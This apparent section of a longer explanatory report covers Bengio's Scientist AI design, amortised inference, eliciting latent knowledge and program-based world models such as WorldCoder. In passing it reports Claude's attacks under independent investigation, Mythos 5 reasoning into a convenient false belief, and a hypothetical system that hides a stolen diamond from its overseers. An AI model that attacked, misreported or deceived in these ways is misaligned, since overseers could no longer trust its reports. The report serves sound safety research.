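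Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with access to staff and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks from September and could be extended. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed related claims for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

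## A proposal to build the two parts separately

Anthropic's investigators struggled to explain Claude's attacks partly because a single network held the model's beliefs and did its reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to separate the two from the start. He first argued for this in 2023 with Edward Hu, then a doctoral student. Their paper, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, defines reasoning as knowledge plus inference and describes language models' reliance on one network for both as an "Achilles' heel".

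Bengio and Hu use the board game Go as an example. The rules are short, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. They conclude that a world model should be compact, so that it generalises from limited data, while the inference machine that draws answers from it should be as large as possible. A single network that does both jobs can learn an overcomplicated world model.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a plan for "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's researchers have since changed the design in ways that matter for diagnosing failures.

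### From theories to an answer

In the 2025 plan, the world model is a neural network that generates theories, each a set of statements about what causes what. It should generate each theory in proportion to its posterior probability, which is higher when the theory makes the data more probable and when the theory is shorter. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability.

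The inference machine is a second network. It takes a question and returns a probability, which should be the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by how credible each theory is:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a laboratory asks whether heating a new compound will release a toxic gas, and three theories each fit the data to some degree. The numbers are invented.

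| Theory | Length (bits) | Prior, relative to A | Probability it gives the data | Posterior | Chance of gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| B | 22 | 1/4 | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| C | 23 | 1/8 | 40% | 20% | 90% |

The correct answer from this world model is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 20%. A system that committed to theory A, which is as credible as any other, would put the risk at zero.

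Now suppose the inference machine answers 14%. The six-point gap is an inference error, and more computation should reduce it. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of doubt "computational uncertainty". But only more data about the compound can settle the disagreement between the theories.

An overseer can allow for the first kind of doubt with a safety margin. If the machine's answers are within eight points of the correct average, an answer of 14% means the correct average lies between 6% and 22%. A laboratory that accepts risks of up to 15% should therefore go ahead only if the answer is 7% or lower.

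The world model would learn from real observations, while the inference machine could learn mostly from invented cases. The world model would generate a theory and a situation, and the inference machine would be trained to answer questions about them. This is amortised inference, with the world model as the simulator. Both networks would rely on generative flow networks, a method for training a network to produce objects with probability proportional to a score. As of 2025, researchers had used such methods only for short theories in narrow domains.

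### What remains of the separation in 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with a less distinct world model. One network, the Predictor, estimates the probability of any statement, including statements about things nobody has observed. Another component, the Explainer, suggests which unobserved statements might help answer a question, but the Predictor supplies their probabilities. Much of the system's knowledge and inference is therefore in the same network again.

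The paper suggests one way to keep a division in the training, by splitting the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) into two terms:

total loss = loss on explaining past data + loss on predicting the future, with the explanations held fixed

The second term cannot directly reward the Predictor for changing its explanations of the past to improve its forecasts. This restriction is mainly for safety, to keep the Predictor from adopting a belief because of what would happen if it announced that belief. But if the same weights produce both explanations and forecasts, adjusting them for one may still change the other.

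This makes a substitution test harder. If the system had two networks, an engineer could keep the theories and replace the inference machine with a slow, exact calculation. In the 2026 design, the engineer can compare the Predictor's immediate answer with the average of its answers over many of the Explainer's suggestions. A large gap would reveal an inference error in at least one of the two results, but agreement would prove little, because both use the Predictor's probabilities.

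### The argument in five steps

The case for separation runs as follows:

1. The amount of data limits what a system can know, and the amount of computation limits how well it can reason from what it knows.
2. A separate inference machine can train on as many questions to the world model as its developers can afford.
3. The world model provides a standard for checking the answers.
4. Inference error should therefore shrink as computation grows.
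5. What remains is uncertainty about the world, which the system can state as a probability.

Go and physics support the contrast between data and computation. A few equations describe how molecules behave, but working out the properties of a large molecule from them can be beyond any computer. Go is a favourable case, though, because programmers give the system the rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that such systems dominate in games and simulations with known rules, but have generally done less well when they had to learn the rules. Much useful knowledge, such as the opening hours of every pharmacy in Montreal, also has no short description.

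Practice questions are unlimited, but their quality depends on the world model. If every theory wrongly implies that a compound is safe, a billion practice questions will teach the inference machine to repeat the mistake precisely. Bengio and colleagues warn of "false treasures" that exist only in the model, which planners tend to find and exploit. They propose averaging over theories as a safeguard, since a treasure that appears in one theory out of ten adds little to the average. This protects the system only if some of the other theories correctly show that the treasure doesn't exist.

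Checking an answer is easier than finding it, but a check can miss errors. Suppose the world model puts the chance of rain at 20% and the chance of wet grass at 90% if it rains and 15% if it doesn't. The grass is then wet 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% of the time, and the chance that it rained, given wet grass, is 0.18/0.30, or 60%. By Bayes' rule, any correct pair of answers must satisfy:

P(wet) × P(rain | wet) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = 0.18

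An inference machine that answers 30% and 80% fails this check, because their product is 0.24. One that answers 36% and 50% passes, although both numbers are wrong. A further check against the chance of wet grass without rain would catch this error. In a realistic model, a complete check would have to cover the countless possible causes of wet grass, which is the calculation the network was meant to avoid.

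The promise that errors shrink with computation applies only in the limit. The training objective has a single best solution, the exact posterior, and a network that reached it would make no inference error, but training may stop short of it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where a searcher who never visits a region can't know that it contains a peak. The 2026 paper assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask, and leaves measuring the remaining error to future work. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a plan to train the system to estimate its own error.

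When the system states its remaining uncertainty, it can weigh only the theories it has. The 2026 paper requires that at least one possible theory be correct, and defends this by allowing any theory that people can write in natural language, mathematics or code. But if the search never finds a correct theory, the system will have only wrong ones to weigh and may be confident but mistaken.

### Learning a world model takes inference

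Weighing theories against data itself requires inference, so the two parts cannot be fully independent. Bengio and Hu noted in 2023 that the inference machine would also have to help train the world model. The reason given in the 2025 paper is that weighing a theory requires calculating how probable the theory makes the data. For most theories this calculation is too large to do exactly, so the inference machine has to estimate it.

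According to the paper, these estimates are likely to be too low for theories that require a lot of computation. Suppose theory C is one of them, and the inference machine estimates that it gives the data a probability of 5% instead of the correct 40%. C's posterior falls from 20% to 3%, and the system's estimate of the chance of toxic gas falls from 20% to about 5%. An engineer who then replaced the inference machine with an exact calculation would still get about 5%, because the earlier mistake is now part of the world model. Like Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, this is a world-model error if we count only the steps after the question arrives, and an inference error if we start from the data.

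Bengio and colleagues see some benefit in this bias. Quantum physics is more accurate than chemistry, but a chemist with limited computing power makes better predictions about large molecules with chemical theories. A system that prefers theories that need less computation would favor such approximations. But needing less computation doesn't make a theory safer to rely on, and in the example this preference removed the only theory that indicated a serious danger. To find such errors, engineers could sample the theories the system has nearly discarded and recalculate their weights with a slower method. They could also give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, as the 2025 paper recommends, so that it at least considers those.

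### Eliciting latent knowledge

Separation helps overseers only if they understand what the world model's variables stand for. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Their example is a system that guards a diamond. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, the system may have information that the diamond is gone but still report that it is safe. People trained the system on cases they could judge, where "the diamond is there" and "a person watching the camera would think the diamond is there" were either both true or both false. A system that reports the truth and one that predicts human opinion would therefore do equally well in training.

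The first step in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* is to have a program sort the training text into two forms. Measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that someone made a statement, with the source and date. If a web page claimed that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn only that the page's author made the claim.

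During training, the Predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true, because its truth may explain why someone made it. For example, the shape of the Earth explains sailors' logs, satellite photographs and most textbooks, but group loyalty better explains the flat-Earth page. Users could then ask questions in the factual form and get the Predictor's estimate of the truth instead of a guess at what a person would write.

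A variable labelled "X is true" might mean something else. For a drug that nobody has tested properly, a variable that meant "most experts would call this drug safe" might explain the medical literature about as well as one that meant "this drug is safe". An overseer who took the first to mean the second would misdiagnose any failure that followed. The confusion over disc colours in Othello-GPT is a milder precedent.

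Bengio and colleagues reply that the same variable also has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They argue that a hidden meaning that differed from the plain one would need a longer description and would explain the evidence as a whole less well. Their argument is plausible where the data include measurements that contradict the experts, but weaker for subjects such as people's intentions, where almost all the evidence is what people have said.

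In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claims only a partial solution. The system might not report everything it has worked out, but with enough data and computation its confident answers should be reliable. If so, an overseer could treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. When an audience member asked which part might be hardest, Bengio said the variables' meanings might drift, and suggested checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model would give. That test would catch odd interpretations but might miss a drift towards human opinion, since an ordinary model also learned from human text.

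The 2026 paper also states that the problem is "not fully resolved", because the network could contain information that never appears in its written explanations. Activation probes would still be useful for such a system.

### Learning causes without acting

Another objection is that a system that only reads cannot learn what causes what. Suppose houses with burglar alarms have more break-ins. Perhaps alarms attract burglars, or people install them after a burglary. Both theories can match the recorded numbers exactly, but they imply different results if everyone removed their alarms. An agent could test them by removing some alarms and checking whether break-ins fall.

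Scientist AI can also use dates to narrow the choice between theories. A cause cannot come after its effect, and the 2026 design excludes theories that break this rule. The data also include experiments that people have already carried out. If the data don't settle the choice, both theories should keep some weight, and the system can recommend the most informative experiment. People would then decide whether to run it. In principle this answers the objection, but a company whose agents run their own experiments may learn faster. Bengio and colleagues accept this disadvantage for the Predictor, because training it on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure to influence the world, which they want to avoid.

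### The progress of single networks

Bengio and Hu thought further scaling was unlikely to make language models reliable, and pointed to tasks on which larger models did worse. Single networks have since improved far more than this suggested, as GPT-5's results on factual recall and long sums show. A system evidently does not need to separate knowledge from inference to reason accurately at length.

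But developers achieved these gains partly by training models to write out their reasoning, not by scaling alone. The 2023 post had suggested a similar short-term step, having a model generate an "inner voice" to explain what it reads. The post's prediction about reliability has held up better than its prediction about ability. Mythos 5, for example, was very capable but still reasoned its way to a false belief that suited its task.

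The case for separation therefore now depends more on diagnosis and safety than on performance, and it remains largely untested. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that training Scientist AI should cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, but that even a rough early version was still only planned.

### World models written as programs

Some smaller systems already keep the two parts separate. In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, a language model writes the world model as a Python program. The program takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. An ordinary planner uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. When the real result differs from the program's prediction, the language model revises the code until the program reproduces everything the agent has observed.

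Suppose such an agent has to push a crate onto a marked square. Its program contains the rule "when the robot pushes a crate, both move one square", with no condition about walls. The planner finds a six-move plan that pushes the crate through a wall. On the fourth move the crate stays put, although the program predicted it would move. The plan was correct according to the program, so this is a world-model error, and an engineer can find the faulty line and add the missing condition.

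After the correction, the planner examines 1,000 positions and stops without finding a plan. When the engineer lets it search further in the same program, it finds a working plan of 14 moves, so the second failure is an inference error. Each diagnosis takes one comparison, and neither requires the engineer to guess what the agent's world model contains.

The original program had matched all the agent's records because the agent had never pushed a crate against a wall. A program can also be wrong by ruling out moves that are possible. If the code made crates immovable, the planner would find no solution and the agent would never try a push, so no prediction would fail. WorldCoder deals with this by requiring optimism, which means the program must fit the records and also allow the planner to reach a reward. The agent then tries the plan and learns from the result.

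This requirement links the two parts again. If the planner stops searching too early on a correct program, the language model may rewrite the program to make the goal look reachable, turning an inference error into a world-model error. Engineers can reduce this risk by running a longer search before they allow a rewrite.

PoE-World, a 2025 system from a team that also included Tang and Ellis, extends the approach to video games, where one program for everything becomes unwieldy. A language model writes many small programs, each predicting one aspect of what happens next, and the system multiplies their predictions:

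p(next state) ∝ p<sub>1</sub>(next state)<sup>w<sub>1</sub></sup> × p<sub>2</sub>(next state)<sup>w<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

Training on observations sets the weights, w. Suppose a ball is about to reach a paddle. One program gives it an 80% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of bouncing back, while another gives 10% and 90%. With weights of 1 and 2, the scores are 0.8 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.008 for continuing and 0.2 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.162 for bouncing, so the combined chance of a bounce is about 95%. If the ball continues instead, an engineer can see which program was wrong and whether its weight was too high.

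Both systems learned from much less experience than conventional deep reinforcement learning usually needs. WorldCoder, tested on grid worlds and simulated household tasks, also needed less language-model computation than agents that consult a language model before each action, because it calls the model only to write or revise its program. It could adapt to a new environment by editing that program. PoE-World learned usable models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations, and its planner could handle levels it had not seen.

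These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of separation, because the language model already knew a good deal about doors, keys and bouncing balls before it wrote any code, whereas a reinforcement learning agent typically starts with no such knowledge. The fairer comparison is with agents that use a language model to choose each action, and WorldCoder's reported advantage over those was that it needed less computation. The systems also worked in small worlds whose objects a program can list, unlike the open internet that Mythos 5 explored.
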